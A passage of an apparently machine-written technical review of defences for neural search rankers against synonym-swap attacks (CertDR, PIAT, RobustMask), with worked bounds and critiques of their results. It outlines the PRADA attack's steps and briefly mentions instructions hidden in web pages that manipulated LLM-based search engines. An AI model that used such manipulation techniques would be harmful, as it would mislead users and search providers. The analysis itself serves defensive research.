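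"Success" here means any rise in position. In one example, changes such as "today" to "currently" and "useful" to "helpful" moved a page about Japan's government from position 60 to 35, but a move from 60 to 59 would have counted equally. The 96.7% figure does not measure the share of attacked documents that reach the first K positions, for which Liu and colleagues list a separate measure, the boosted top-K rate.

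### The definition of certified top-K robustness

The same research group later developed a defence. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first defines what a certificate for a ranked list should guarantee. It focuses on the top of the list, citing click-through rates of 36.4% for the first search result, 12.5% for the second and 2.2% for the tenth.

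Let S(d) be every version of document d that an attacker can make by replacing any of its words with synonyms from a fixed table. A ranking model is certified top-K robust on the list for a query if

position of d′ > K, for every document d below position K and every d′ in S(d)

The definition can also limit the share of words that the attacker may replace. Wu and colleagues certify the hardest case, in which the attacker may replace every word. A document then has far too many versions to check one by one.

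The list meets the definition if no altered document from below position K can score as high as the document at position K. This condition also covers a coordinated attack, in which the owners of all the lower documents edit them at once. The ranker scores each document separately, so those edits don't change the scores of the first K documents.

### A limit on how far a score can rise

CertDR adapts SAFER, Ye and colleagues' method for text classifiers, to any ranker that gives each document a relevance score between 0 and 1. Like SAFER, it makes copies of each document by replacing every word with a random one from that word's perturbation set of near synonyms. It then sorts the documents by their smoothed scores, where a document's smoothed score is the ranker's average score over its copies. SAFER takes a vote over the copies instead, which works for a classifier but would discard the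 small differences in relevance that determine a ranking.

A word's overlap is again the smallest share of its perturbation set that any of its synonyms' sets also contain, assuming that all these sets have the same size. By the total variation bound, the smoothed score of any altered version d′ satisfies

smoothed score of d′ ≤ smoothed score of d + r(d)

r(d) = 1 − (overlap of word 1) × (overlap of word 2) × …

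Wu and colleagues prove that some ranker reaches this limit, so no smaller one is valid without more information about the model.

Suppose ten words in a document have an overlap of 0.95 and all the others have an overlap of 1. Then r(d) = 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40. If the document is in 11th place with a smoothed score of 0.35, no choice of synonyms can raise its score above 0.75, so it cannot overtake a document in tenth place with a score of 0.90.

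### The certification test

CertDR applies this reasoning to the whole list with one inequality:

(score at position K) − (score at position K + 1) > largest r(d) among the documents below K

No document below position K scores higher than the one at K + 1, and none can raise its score by more than the largest r(d). If the inequality holds, none of them can reach the score at position K. The gap only has to exceed the limit, not twice the limit as in SAFER, because an edit to one document cannot lower another document's score.

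The test is stricter than it needs to be, because the highest score below position K and the largest r(d) may belong to different documents. For example, if the document at position K scores 0.90, the next one might score 0.60 and be able to rise by 0.20, while a document far down the list scores 0.10 and can rise by 0.70. Neither can exceed 0.80, so the list is safe. CertDR does not certify it, because the gap of 0.30 between 0.90 and 0.60 is smaller than the largest limit, 0.70. An earlier step in the proof by Wu and colleagues adds each document's limit to its own score, and a test based on that step would certify this list.

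### Why long documents are hard to certify

The limit r(d) is a product over words, so it approaches 1 as the number of replaceable words grows. The table gives r(d) when every replaceable word has the same overlap. Its second and fourth rows use the average lengths of MS MARCO passages and documents.

| Replaceable words | Overlap 0.95 | Overlap 0.99 | Overlap 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
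| 58 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 1,129 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

A limit of 1.00 makes certification impossible, since two scores can't differ by more than 1. A document of average length can therefore be certified only if nearly all its words have an overlap of exactly 1, which is the case for words that have no synonyms or belong to small synonym groups.

Allowing the attacker to replace every word makes the problem much worse. If the attacker may change only 50 words, as in PRADA, the product includes only the 50 smallest overlaps. If every overlap is 0.99, this lowers the limit for a 1,129-word document from 1.00 to 0.39. The certificates in CertDR's experiments therefore cover a far stronger attacker than the one used in the tests.

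Document length also matters because the test uses the largest limit in the list. With K = 10 and 100 candidates, one long document among the 90 below position 10 can prevent certification, even if it ranks last and has almost no chance of reaching the top 10.

### Sampling error

CertDR estimates each smoothed score from 1,000 random copies of the document. Wu and colleagues take the allowance for error from Ye and colleagues:

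error = 2 · √( (ln(1/δ) + ln 2) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of copies and δ is the permitted chance of a false certificate. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the root is √(3.69/2,000) ≈ 0.043. The error is twice that, 0.086, because the test compares two estimated scores, each of which may be off by 0.043.

The gap must exceed the largest r(d) by at least this amount. In the example with scores of 0.90 and 0.35, the gap of 0.55 exceeds 0.40 + 0.086, so the list passes if no other document has a larger r(d). If the document at position 10 scored 0.80 instead of 0.90, the gap would be 0.45 and the list would fail, although that gap would be enough if the scores were exact. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

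The allowance of 0.086 applies to only two scores and requires the order of the list to be known. If the same samples also determine that order, a document further down may have a higher true score than the one at position K + 1. Applying the same inequality to all 100 candidates at once gives an error of about 0.12. Scoring 1,000 copies of every candidate would also take 100,000 runs of BERT for each query, compared with 100 for ordinary reranking.

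### Training on noised documents

A ranker trained on normal text does poorly on documents full of random synonyms. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the training documents with noised copies, made in the same way as the copies used for smoothing. For a noised relevant document d⁺ and a noised irrelevant one d⁻, the loss is

max(0, 1 − f(q, d⁺) + f(q, d⁻))

where f(q, d) is the ranker's score for document d and query q. The loss falls as the relevant document's lead grows. The certificate is valid however the ranker was trained, so this step affects only the quality of the ranking and the size of the gaps.

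The table gives BERT's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on unaltered MS MARCO documents, counting the first relevant result only if it appears in the top 10 or 100.

| Ranker | MRR@10 | MRR@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4428 | 0.4470 |
| Smoothed, ordinary training | 0.2259 | 0.2416 |
| Smoothed, trained on noised documents | 0.3635 | 0.3722 |

Smoothing alone cuts MRR@10 roughly in half. Noise training recovers most of the loss but leaves the score 18% below the original. Wu and colleagues call the drop moderate, but a search engine would have to use the less accurate model on every query, including the many that nobody attacks and those for which CertDR cannot issue a certificate.

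### How many lists CertDR certifies

Wu and colleagues measured the share of 200 queries whose lists passed the test. They compared BERT with BM25, a traditional formula based on the query words in a document, and with Duet, an older neural ranker. All figures are percentages, and one query is 0.5%.

| K | BERT, documents | BERT, passages | Duet, documents | Duet, passages | BM25, documents | BM25, passages |
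|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With BERT, CertDR certified the first result for 31 of the 200 document queries and the first ten results for only six. SAFER, by comparison, certified 87.35% of film reviews with the same kind of model. Wu and colleagues suggest that ranking is more complex than classification, and that a condition on a whole list is harder to meet than one on a single text.

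The arithmetic of the test gives a simpler reason. All scores are between 0 and 1, so the 99 gaps between neighbours in a list of 100 add up to at most 1. Sampling error alone requires a gap of more than 0.086, and at most 11 gaps in a list can be that large. CertDR could therefore certify each list for at most 11 of the 99 possible values of K, even if synonyms had no effect on the scores.

Certification then depends largely on where the large score gaps are. Each MS MARCO document query has only one relevant document, so a good ranker should leave a gap just below it. The documents in 10th and 11th place are usually both irrelevant and may have nearly equal scores. This would explain why certification becomes rare as K grows, and why passages do no better than documents at K = 1 with BERT, despite being a twentieth of the length. Length matters more at K = 10, where CertDR certifies three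 times as many passage lists as document lists.

A certificate for one value of K does not imply a certificate for another. With BERT, CertDR certified the first five passages for 30 queries but the first four for only 15. If there is a large score gap below the fifth passage, no lower passage can enter the first five, but the fifth may still overtake the fourth.

Comparing rankers by certified share has limited value because the gap depends on how a ranker spreads its scores between 0 and 1, while the limit r(d) depends only on the words. Two rankers that put every set of texts in the same order can therefore have different gaps and different certified shares. Wu and colleagues also note that some of BM25's rankings remain certified at large K. They attribute this to its use of word statistics, which they consider more robust than learned word vectors. For documents, however, BM25's certified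 share of 0.5% from K = 30 to K = 90 is a single query at each value of K.

### Attacks on certified lists

Wu and colleagues also attacked BERT with PRADA and compared CertDR with data augmentation, an empirical defence that adds two randomly altered versions of each document to the training set. They did not test adversarial training, because running an attack at every training step would have been too slow.

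| Defence | Success on documents | Success on passages | Lists included |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 91.4% | All |
| Data augmentation | 57.0% | 64.6% | All |
| CertDR | 40.0% | 57.4% | Certified only |

CertDR's success rates, the lowest reported, are not directly comparable with the other models' because they include only lists that passed the certification test, at K = 10 for documents and K = 5 for passages. About six of the 200 document queries and 30 of the passage queries passed. These lists passed because they have large score gaps and documents whose scores cannot rise much, so they are probably harder to attack under any defence. A fair test would attack CertDR on all 200 lists, or the other models on the same certified lists. The document sample is also tiny. With nine attacks on each of six lists, the margin of error around 40.0% is about 13 points, even if attacks on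 the same list are treated as independent.

Attacks can succeed 40% of the time on lists with a proof of robustness because the attack and the certificate use different criteria. An attack succeeds if it raises a document by even one place, while the certificate concerns only entry into the first K. For example, a synonym attack that moves a document from position 60 to 35 in a list certified at K = 10 succeeds without contradicting the certificate. Only a move into the first ten would contradict it, and the theorem rules this out, apart from the permitted 5% chance of a false certificate. The boosted top-K rate would be the right measure for checking the guarantee, but the experiments report only rises in position.

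### Edits and queries outside the certificate

The certificate does not guarantee the order of the first K results. The owner of the second result may still be able to move it into first place, where the cited click-through rate is almost three times as high. Wu and colleagues suggest guaranteeing this order as future work. Documents below position K can also overtake one another, which matters to anyone who reads past the first page.

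The guarantee covers only synonyms in the defender's table. CertDR builds its perturbation sets from the attack's own synonym lists, an advantage that a real search engine would not have. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this assumption unrealistic in *RobustMask*. One unlisted word is enough to void the guarantee. If the unlisted word's perturbation set shares nothing with the original word's, the two versions of the document have no random copies in common, and the score could in principle rise to 1. Ye and colleagues had recognised the same gap in SAFER and suggested, as a naive first remedy, adding a token for unknown words to every synonym set.

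The guarantee also doesn't cover inserted text, repeated query words or rewritten sentences. Such changes have become easier to produce since 2022. *RLRF* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to write documents that rank higher. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes research on search engines that use a language model to write answers, in which instructions hidden in web pages changed how the engines ranked their sources. It also cites a finding that these engines' retrieval stage removes classical black-hat SEO, but that manipulation aimed at the model that writes the answer still works.

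Each certificate applies to one query and one set of 100 candidates. CertDR assumes that nobody tampers with the query, and a user who words it differently gets a different list, which needs its own certificate. Edits that fool the first-stage retriever may also bring an outside page into the candidate set. The certification test did not include that page's score, so the page could appear anywhere in the final ranking.

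A certified list can still be a bad one. Certified accuracy for classifiers counts only correct answers, but the share of certified lists includes those whose first K results are all irrelevant. Some of those results may even have reached the top through a synonym attack before the search engine ran the test, and the certificate would then protect them from competitors using the same attack. To rule this out, the search engine would need a second test that checks that no synonym version of a document in the first K would score below the document at K + 1. The total variation bound could support such a test because it limits how far a score can fall as well as how far it can rise.

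## PIAT: adversarial training for search rankings

Wu and colleagues left adversarial training out of their tests of CertDR because they considered it too slow, but largely the same research group later tried it. In *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced PIAT, which trains a ranker to keep documents in the same positions after someone swaps some of their words for synonyms. PIAT is an empirical defence that applies the approach of TRADES to ranked lists. Rankers trained with PIAT did better against the PRADA attack than the alternatives they tested, and ranked unaltered passages slightly better than ordinarily trained rankers. They claim "theoretical guarantees", but these do not cover any particular ranked list.

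### Natural, boundary and robust ranking error

TRADES splits a classifier's robust error into natural and boundary error. Liu and colleagues do the same for rankers, with a document's position in place of an image's label. For a random query and one of its candidate documents:

- Natural ranking error is the chance that the ranker puts the unaltered document in the wrong position.
- Boundary ranking error is the chance that the position is right but some allowed edit changes it.
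- Robust ranking error is the chance that at least one allowed version of the document, including the original, gets the wrong position.

As for classifiers, natural and boundary error cannot overlap, so

robust ranking error = natural ranking error + boundary ranking error

Measuring boundary error requires knowing each document's correct position, which training data rarely provide. The central theorem replaces it with a quantity that needs no labels. Let C be the event that the document starts in its correct position, and M the event that some allowed edit moves it. Then

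boundary ranking error = P(C and M) ≤ P(M)

because C and M can only occur together if M occurs. If a ranker never moves a document after an allowed edit, P(M) is zero and so is its boundary error.

The bound also counts moves that do no harm. Suppose a list has ten documents, four of them in the right position. Allowed edits can move one of those four and five of the other six. Boundary error is 10%, but the bound is 60%. The extra 50 points come from documents that were already in the wrong position, and some of the edits may move them to the right one. The bound also counts edits that lower a document's position, which its owner has no reason to make.

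The bound is probably very loose on MS MARCO, where most queries have only one passage labelled relevant and the other candidates have no correct order. A swap between two irrelevant passages at positions 70 and 71 counts as much as one that pushes the only relevant passage out of first place. Certified top-K robustness is less strict, because it counts only moves that bring a document into the first K positions.

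### The training loss

Like TRADES, PIAT replaces an error that gradient descent can't reduce directly with a smooth measure, here of how far the attacked list differs from the original:

loss = ranking loss on unaltered documents + λ · difference between the original and attacked lists

The ranking loss uses relevance labels and rewards effectiveness. The difference term compares the ranker's output before and after the attack, and λ sets its weight. Each training step has four parts:

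1. Score a query's candidate documents with the current ranker.
2. Use an attack to find synonym swaps that promote some of them.
3. Score the altered documents and measure how far the list has changed.
4. Change the weights to lower the combined loss.

Plain adversarial training adds the altered documents to the training data and applies the ordinary ranking loss to them, so each of these needs a relevance label. PIAT instead uses the original list as the target for the attacked list.

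### Three ways to compare the lists

Liu and colleagues tried three measures of difference, all from earlier work on probability and ranking. Two turn each list of scores into probabilities. Document i gets the probability e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all documents j), where s_i is its score. Let p be a document's probability in the original list and q its probability in the attacked one.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all documents. It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical.

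ListNet uses cross-entropy, the sum of −p · ln q, which equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the original list. If training treats the original shares as fixed, the two measures have the same gradient.

ListMLE uses only the order of the original list, not its scores. It imagines rebuilding that order from the top, picking one document at a time from those that remain, with chances in proportion to e^s under the attacked scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of picking every document in the original order:

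ListMLE = sum over positions i of [ ln(sum of e^(s_j) over documents j at position i or below) − s_i ]

Suppose four documents have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The terms for the first three positions are 0.440, 0.408 and 0.313, and the last is always zero because only one document remains. The terms add up to a loss of 1.16, which corresponds to a 31% chance of reproducing the order.

An attacker raises the last document's score from 0 to 3.5, which puts it first. The terms become 1.148, 1.766 and 2.579. The loss rises to 5.49, and the chance of reproducing the original order falls to 0.4%. All three terms grow because each compares one of the other documents with the promoted document, which now outscores it.

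The table compares the three measures on this example and on a weaker attack that lifts the last document only to third place.

| Last document's score | New position | KL divergence | ListNet | ListMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.06 | 1.01 | 2.20 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 5.49 |

The weaker attack raises ListMLE by about a quarter as much as the stronger one does, but it raises KL divergence and ListNet by only a tenth as much. Those two mostly reflect changes at the top of the list, where the shares are large, while ListMLE gives more weight to moves lower down. This may help ListMLE against PRADA, whose success rate counts a rise of even one place anywhere in the list.

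ListMLE also stays above zero when nothing has changed, so training can lower it further by widening the gaps between scores. If the four scores were 6, 4, 2 and 0, the loss without an attack would be 0.41 instead of 1.16. Wider gaps make it harder for a document to overtake its neighbours, unless the attacker's effect on the scores grows at the same rate.

### What the weight does

The weight λ works like β in TRADES. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and a very large value can produce a ranker that is perfectly stable but too inaccurate to be useful.

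The three measures allow different useless solutions. KL divergence is zero if the ranker gives every document the same score. ListMLE penalises equal scores, with a loss of 3.18 for four documents, but its loss is low for any widely spaced order that synonyms cannot change. Sorting passages by word count would be one example, because replacing a word with a single-word synonym doesn't change the count. The ranking loss is the only part of the objective that connects the order to relevance.

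A value of λ that works for one measure may not suit another. In the example, the attack that puts the last document first adds 4.33 to ListMLE but only 0.60 to KL divergence. At that point, the gradient pushing the document's score back down is also more than four times as large for ListMLE.

### Results with BERT

Liu and colleagues tested rankers on MS MARCO passages. They used 1,000 queries and attacked nine passages for each, with up to 20 word substitutions per passage. The table gives the results for BERT. As in the PRADA experiments, an attack succeeds if the passage rises by at least one place.

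| Defence | Clean MRR@10 | MRR@10 under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1% |
| CertDR | 0.3202 | 0.3026 | 56.9% (certified lists only) |
| PIAT with ListMLE | 0.3910 | 0.3705 | 38.3% |

PIAT has the best figure in every column. Under attack, its MRR falls by 0.02, compared with 0.06 for the undefended ranker. A fall of 0.02 is equivalent to the highest-ranked relevant result dropping from first place to second for 4% of queries, and a fall of 0.06 is equivalent to that happening for 12%.

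Plain adversarial training lowers clean MRR by 0.009 but raises MRR under attack by 0.023, so it would improve a search engine's average MRR only if more than 28% of queries faced attacks like these. PIAT is better than standard training whatever the share of queries attacked.

Even under attack, CertDR has a lower MRR than a model with no defence (0.3026 compared with 0.3225). Attacks change its rankings less, but smoothing has already made them so much less accurate that users would still see worse results. Its success rate of 56.9% is again not comparable with the others, because it covers only certified lists.

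PIAT raises MRR on unaltered passages by only 0.0079, equivalent to moving the first relevant result from second place to first for 1.6% of queries. An MRR of about 0.38 measured on 1,000 queries can have a standard error of up to 0.015, although testing two rankers on the same queries can give a more precise comparison. The fall in attack success from 55.1% to 38.3%, across 9,000 attacked passages, is far too large to be due to chance.

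Even so, more than a third of the attacks on PIAT succeeded. Many of these successes may be harmless, because the success rate counts any rise in rank. The modest fall in MRR suggests that most did not displace a relevant result from the top.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem is correct, but it concerns P(M), the chance that some allowed edit moves a document, and nobody knows the value of P(M) for a trained ranker. Finding it would require checking every allowed edit. If each word in a 58-word passage has five synonyms, there are more than 10^29 ways to replace exactly 20 of the words. An attack tries only a few of them, so its success rate can be lower than P(M) but not higher. The two inequalities therefore point in opposite directions:

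boundary ranking error ≤ P(M) ≥ attack success rate

Boundary error and the attack success rate are both at most P(M), but neither limits the other. The 38.3% success rate means that allowed edits can move at least 38.3% of the attacked passages. It sets no upper limit on how many they can move, so it sets no upper limit on boundary error either. Attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers likewise don't prove an upper limit on how many images can be attacked successfully.

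A second problem with the smooth measures is that they can be close to zero even when two documents swap places. In the binary version of TRADES, Zhang and colleagues chose a loss that exceeds 1 whenever an allowed change flips the label, so its average is a valid upper bound on boundary error. KL divergence has no such minimum for a swap. If two documents have scores of 1.00 and 0.99, and an edit raises the lower score to 1.01, they swap places, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00005. Multiplying it by a constant doesn't help, because the scores can always be closer together. ListNet has the same weakness for swaps far down a list, where the shares are tiny.

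If an attack changes the order, the ListMLE loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. This is because some document now scores at least as high as one that used to be above it. When the rebuilding reaches the document that used to be higher, its chance of being picked next is at most one half. The average worst-case ListMLE loss divided by 0.69 is therefore a valid upper bound on the chance that an edit changes the order, but it is too loose to be useful. The four documents in the example give 1.16/0.69 = 168% before any attack, and a probability can't exceed 100% anyway. The bound would be far larger for a search engine that reranks 100 candidates, many with similar scores.

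PIAT's theory is best read as an argument for its training objective. It explains why making lists stable should reduce boundary error, and it gives the designer a weight for balancing stability against effectiveness. Unlike CertDR, it doesn't give a search engine a way to prove that no synonym attack would succeed on a particular list.

CertDR's test is valid for any ranker with scores between 0 and 1, so one could smooth a ranker trained with PIAT and then try to certify its lists. PIAT might help by widening the score gaps that certification depends on, but the ranker would also need training on texts full of random synonyms, which differ from PRADA's few targeted swaps.

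### Training and testing with the same attack

PIAT's training and test attacks both come from PRADA, so the results show how well the ranker resists an attack it has practised against. Wu and colleagues built PRADA in four stages:

1. Send queries to the target ranker and train a substitute model to imitate it, treating the top results as relevant.
2. Use the substitute's gradients to find the words in the document that most affect its score.
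3. Run PGD on the vectors of those words to find the directions that would promote the document.
4. For each of those words in turn, try the synonym closest to the changed vector, and keep it only if the document rises in the target's ranking.

The last stage is greedy. It tries one synonym per word and drops any that brings no immediate rise, so it misses pairs of swaps that work only together. A ranker could learn to resist the synonyms PRADA tends to choose while remaining vulnerable to others on the same list. An attacker with full access to the defended ranker could also use the ranker's own gradients instead of a substitute's.

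More computation may also make an attack stronger. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked a text retriever before and after adversarial training. The training seemed to lower the attack's success rate much more when the search budget was small than when it was larger. The larger budget allowed 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps, while PRADA's final stage checks at most one version of the passage per selected word. PIAT's advantage over plain adversarial training might shrink or grow under a longer search.

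Attacks outside the synonym table are a separate problem, and empirical defences have a poor record against them. *RobustMask*, by a different group (Liu, Chen and colleagues), reports that defences against character-level changes typically lose their effect against word substitutions, and vice versa.

*PACT* (2026) describes a similar defence with a more demanding test. It protects news recommenders from articles rewritten to promote them, and like PIAT it trains for consistent scores before and after the rewriting. Language models from a family excluded from the defence's training wrote all the test attacks. PACT gave the promoted articles less exposure than two competing defences did in all nine combinations of attack and recommender. The attacks had the same aim and method of rewriting as those in training, so the test covered unfamiliar language models but not unfamiliar kinds of attack.

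### Why clean rankings could improve

Robust image classifiers almost always lose clean accuracy, whereas PIAT shows a small gain. This may be because the difference term acts as a regulariser, as the adversarial term in APR does for recommendations. A ranker that scores a passage highly because of one word may do badly when a relevant passage uses a synonym. Training it to ignore synonym swaps could help with ordinary differences in wording between queries and documents.

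Tamber and colleagues provide some support for this idea. One of their methods used consistency training, without any attacks, to teach rerankers to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. Average nDCG over the first ten results rose from 0.615 to 0.623, but the rerankers became no harder to attack with word or character edits.

The gain may also come from unlabelled documents. Like the stability term in TRADES, the difference term needs no labels, so PIAT can apply it to unlabelled documents, which make up nearly all of the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO.

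Research on image classifiers suggests that unlabelled data can be almost as useful as labelled data for learning robustness. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) started from 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added unlabelled ones. Robust accuracy rose by 21.7%, more than 95% of the improvement from the same number of extra labelled images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves, for a simple model with normally distributed classes, that robust generalisation can be almost as easy as ordinary generalisation given enough unlabelled data.

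These robustness results depend on good guesses for the missing labels, which an ordinary model can supply, as in robust self-training. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives an extreme case, in which the labels come from a classifier that makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs but that an attacker can fool on every one of them. PIAT's original lists play a similar role, but with an MRR of 0.38, the ranker often fails to put the labelled passage first. When the original order is wrong, the difference term trains the ranker to preserve the mistake, and only the ranking loss can correct it.

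PIAT also assumes that synonym swaps preserve relevance. If they do, a ranker can in principle be robust without losing effectiveness. But human judges found that PRADA's synonyms did not always preserve meaning. When a swap changes a passage's meaning, the ranker is wrong to keep the passage in the same position, and training for stability makes it ignore a difference that matters to the user.

The published comparison can't separate these explanations because PIAT differs from standard training in several ways. A useful control would be to also train the standard ranker on the same unlabelled passages for stability under random synonym swaps. If its clean MRR rose as much as PIAT's, the attack would explain only the gain in robustness.

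### The cost of generating attacks

PIAT needs attacked documents, which are slow to make. PRADA's last stage alone may score up to 20 versions of a passage. An ordinary training step runs the ranker forwards and backwards once, which takes about as much computation as three scoring passes. PRADA's last stage could therefore take nearly seven times as much computation per passage as the training step. The PGD stage and the substitute model add more, though a defender can skip the substitute because they have the real ranker's gradients.

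Generating all the attacks once, before training, takes less compute, but those attacks target the ranker as it was at the start. As its weights change, the ranker may end up training on old swaps that no longer fool it. Adversarial training for images avoids this by computing a new attack at every step.

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* reports that high-quality adversarial samples remain difficult to generate in large numbers, and presents a faster attack that can produce them in bulk before training. PACT instead limits computation by starting from an already trained recommender, sampling one rewrite for each eligible appearance of an article, and training for only two more passes through the data, a total of 742 weight updates.

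After training, PIAT requires no extra computation. The ranker still scores each document once, whereas CertDR has to score many random copies of it.

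## RobustMask: certifying rankings by masking words

CertDR's certificates hold only if the attacker takes replacement words from the defender's own synonym table. RobustMask, published in December 2025 by Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind PIAT), drops this condition. It hides a random share of a document's words and averages the ranker's scores over many such copies. If an attacker alters only a few words, some copies hide all of them, whatever the new words are. This idea supports a valid certificate, but the paper's theorem is false, so its certified results are unproven.

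### Scoring masked copies

RobustMask adapts RanMASK, a defence for text classifiers that Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, had based on Levine and Feizi's random removal of pixels. For a document of T words, it works as follows:

1. Choose k words at random to stay visible, and replace the others with the placeholder for hidden words that BERT saw in pretraining.
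2. Score the masked copy for the query.
3. Repeat with new random choices, and average the scores.
4. Sort the documents by their average scores.

Liu and colleagues train the ranker to pick the more relevant of two masked passages. BERT's pretraining included guessing hidden words from their context, so masking should disturb it less than CertDR's random synonyms do. They found that averaging over 50, 100 or 200 masked copies of each passage made little difference to effectiveness. They describe the overhead as low, but reranking 1,000 candidates with 50 copies each takes 50,000 runs of the model per query.

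### How far a few altered words can raise a score

The argument that Levine and Feizi made for pixels also works for relevance scores between 0 and 1. If an attacker replaces R words and leaves the rest in place, the average score can rise by at most the probability that at least one altered word stays visible:

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k)/C(T, k)

If one word is altered, Δ equals k/T, the share of the text left visible. The table gives Δ for a passage of 58 words, the average length in MS MARCO.

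| Altered words | 30% masked | 60% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

CertDR's test is valid here too, with Δ in place of its limit for synonyms. With 30% of the words masked, certifying against even one altered word requires a gap of more than 0.71 between the scores at positions K and K + 1. A list can contain only one gap that large, so the test can certify it for at most one value of K.

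The last row covers edits to about 30% of the passage. An attacker can fully answer many queries in seventeen words, so the altered passage may deserve a higher position. In that case, the certificate would guarantee that the passage stays too low in the ranking.

### The extra factor in the printed theorem

Theorem 1 in the paper limits the rise to α · β · Δ instead of Δ. Here α is one divided by the number of possible masks, and β is the average score of the attacked text's masked copies. (At one point the proof also omits the "1 −" from Δ, which would make the limit shrink as the attacker alters more words, but the theorem itself has the correct formula.)

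A two-word document gives a counterexample to the theorem. One word, chosen at random, stays visible, so α is 1/2. The attacker alters one word, so Δ is also 1/2. If the ranker gives a score of 1 when the altered word is visible and 0 otherwise, the original document always scores 0 and the altered one averages 0.5. The score rises by 0.5, but the printed limit is at most 0.25 because β cannot exceed 1.

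The error is that the proof counts a probability twice. Each mask has probability α, and Δ already sums these probabilities over all masks that leave an altered word visible, but the proof multiplies by α again.

The extra factor α is 1/2 in a two-word document, but a 58-word passage with 30% masked has about 2 × 10^14 possible masks, so α is about 5 × 10^-15. The printed limit is then practically zero however many words the attacker changes. According to the theorem, even an attacker who replaced the whole passage with a copy of the top result could not raise its score.

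The test as printed would certify nearly every list of such passages, for every K and for edits to 100% of the text. Liu and colleagues report much lower figures, so their experiments must have used a different test or an extra condition. They say the model refuses more predictions as masking increases, but their pseudocode has no step for refusing.

### Why β cannot be estimated from the original text

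Removing α does not fully repair the method. If β is the average score over only those masked copies that show an altered word, β · Δ is a valid limit, but the defender has to know β for the worst possible edit. In the two-word example, this β is 1 and the limit is exactly 0.5.

RanMASK also uses β · Δ, but it defines β on the original text. This works for a classifier because the attack must lower the probability of the correct class, which can lose only the votes it had before the attack. An attack on a ranker tries to raise a score, and the size of the rise depends on how the ranker scores an altered text that the defender has never seen. Without further information about the ranker, the only safe value of β is 1, which gives Levine and Feizi's limit again.

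Liu and colleagues instead estimate β by choosing random positions, treating them as altered, and scoring masked copies of the original text that show at least one of them. The estimate came out almost equal to the ordinary average score, so they use that score in its place. The two must agree for any ranker, because every mask shows the same number of words and so overlaps with the same number of possible sets of altered positions. Averaging over random positions therefore gives the ordinary average, and the agreement is not evidence about the worst edit.

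For rankings, the substitution makes the estimated limit far too low. If a passage scores 0.05 before the attack, the estimated limit for one altered word is 0.05 × 0.71, or about 0.04, but the valid limit is 0.71. In the two-word example, the original scores 0, so the estimated limit is 0 even without α.

Zeng and colleagues take the same shortcut. It is less harmful for classifiers, because the leading class already has more than half the votes, but it can still produce a false certificate. Suppose a text has ten words, three of which stay visible, and there are two classes. Of the 120 possible masks, 36 show the first word, and the classifier is right on all of them. It is also right on 54 of the other 84, so the correct class gets 75% of the votes. With β estimated as 0.75 and Δ = 0.3, the test gives 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.525, which is above one half, and certifies the text against any change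 to one word. But an attacker who changes the first word can flip all 36 votes, leaving the correct class with 45%.

### Which results depend on the theorem

Liu and colleagues report that RobustMask certifies the top ten results for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. They also report that it certifies over 20% of the documents in the top ten against edits to as much as 30% of their content. Both claims depend on a valid limit on the score. Even with a valid limit, the comparison with CertDR would be uneven, because the attacker in CertDR can replace every word but only with listed synonyms, while the attacker in RobustMask can use any new words but only a limited number of them.

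The share of certified queries on MS MARCO fell as masking increased, even though more masking lowers Δ. At 10% masking, a valid certificate for one altered word in a 58-word passage would need a gap of about 0.90 between the scores of the tenth and eleventh results, which should be rare.

On 20 January 2026, the submission record for Liu and colleagues' paper listed only the first version, from 29 December 2025. The paper does not link to any code that would show which test they ran.

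The effectiveness figures were measured directly and don't depend on the theorem. On MS MARCO, the ranker's MRR@10 was 0.340 after training with 30% of words masked and 0.341 with 60%, compared with 0.343 without masking and 0.319 for CertDR. The first two figures appear to come from a mask-trained ranker reading each full passage once, but a certificate would cover only the average over masked copies. Liu and colleagues tested that average only on TREC DL 2019, which has 43 judged queries, and report a minor decline in most cases.

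### Attack tests by masking rate

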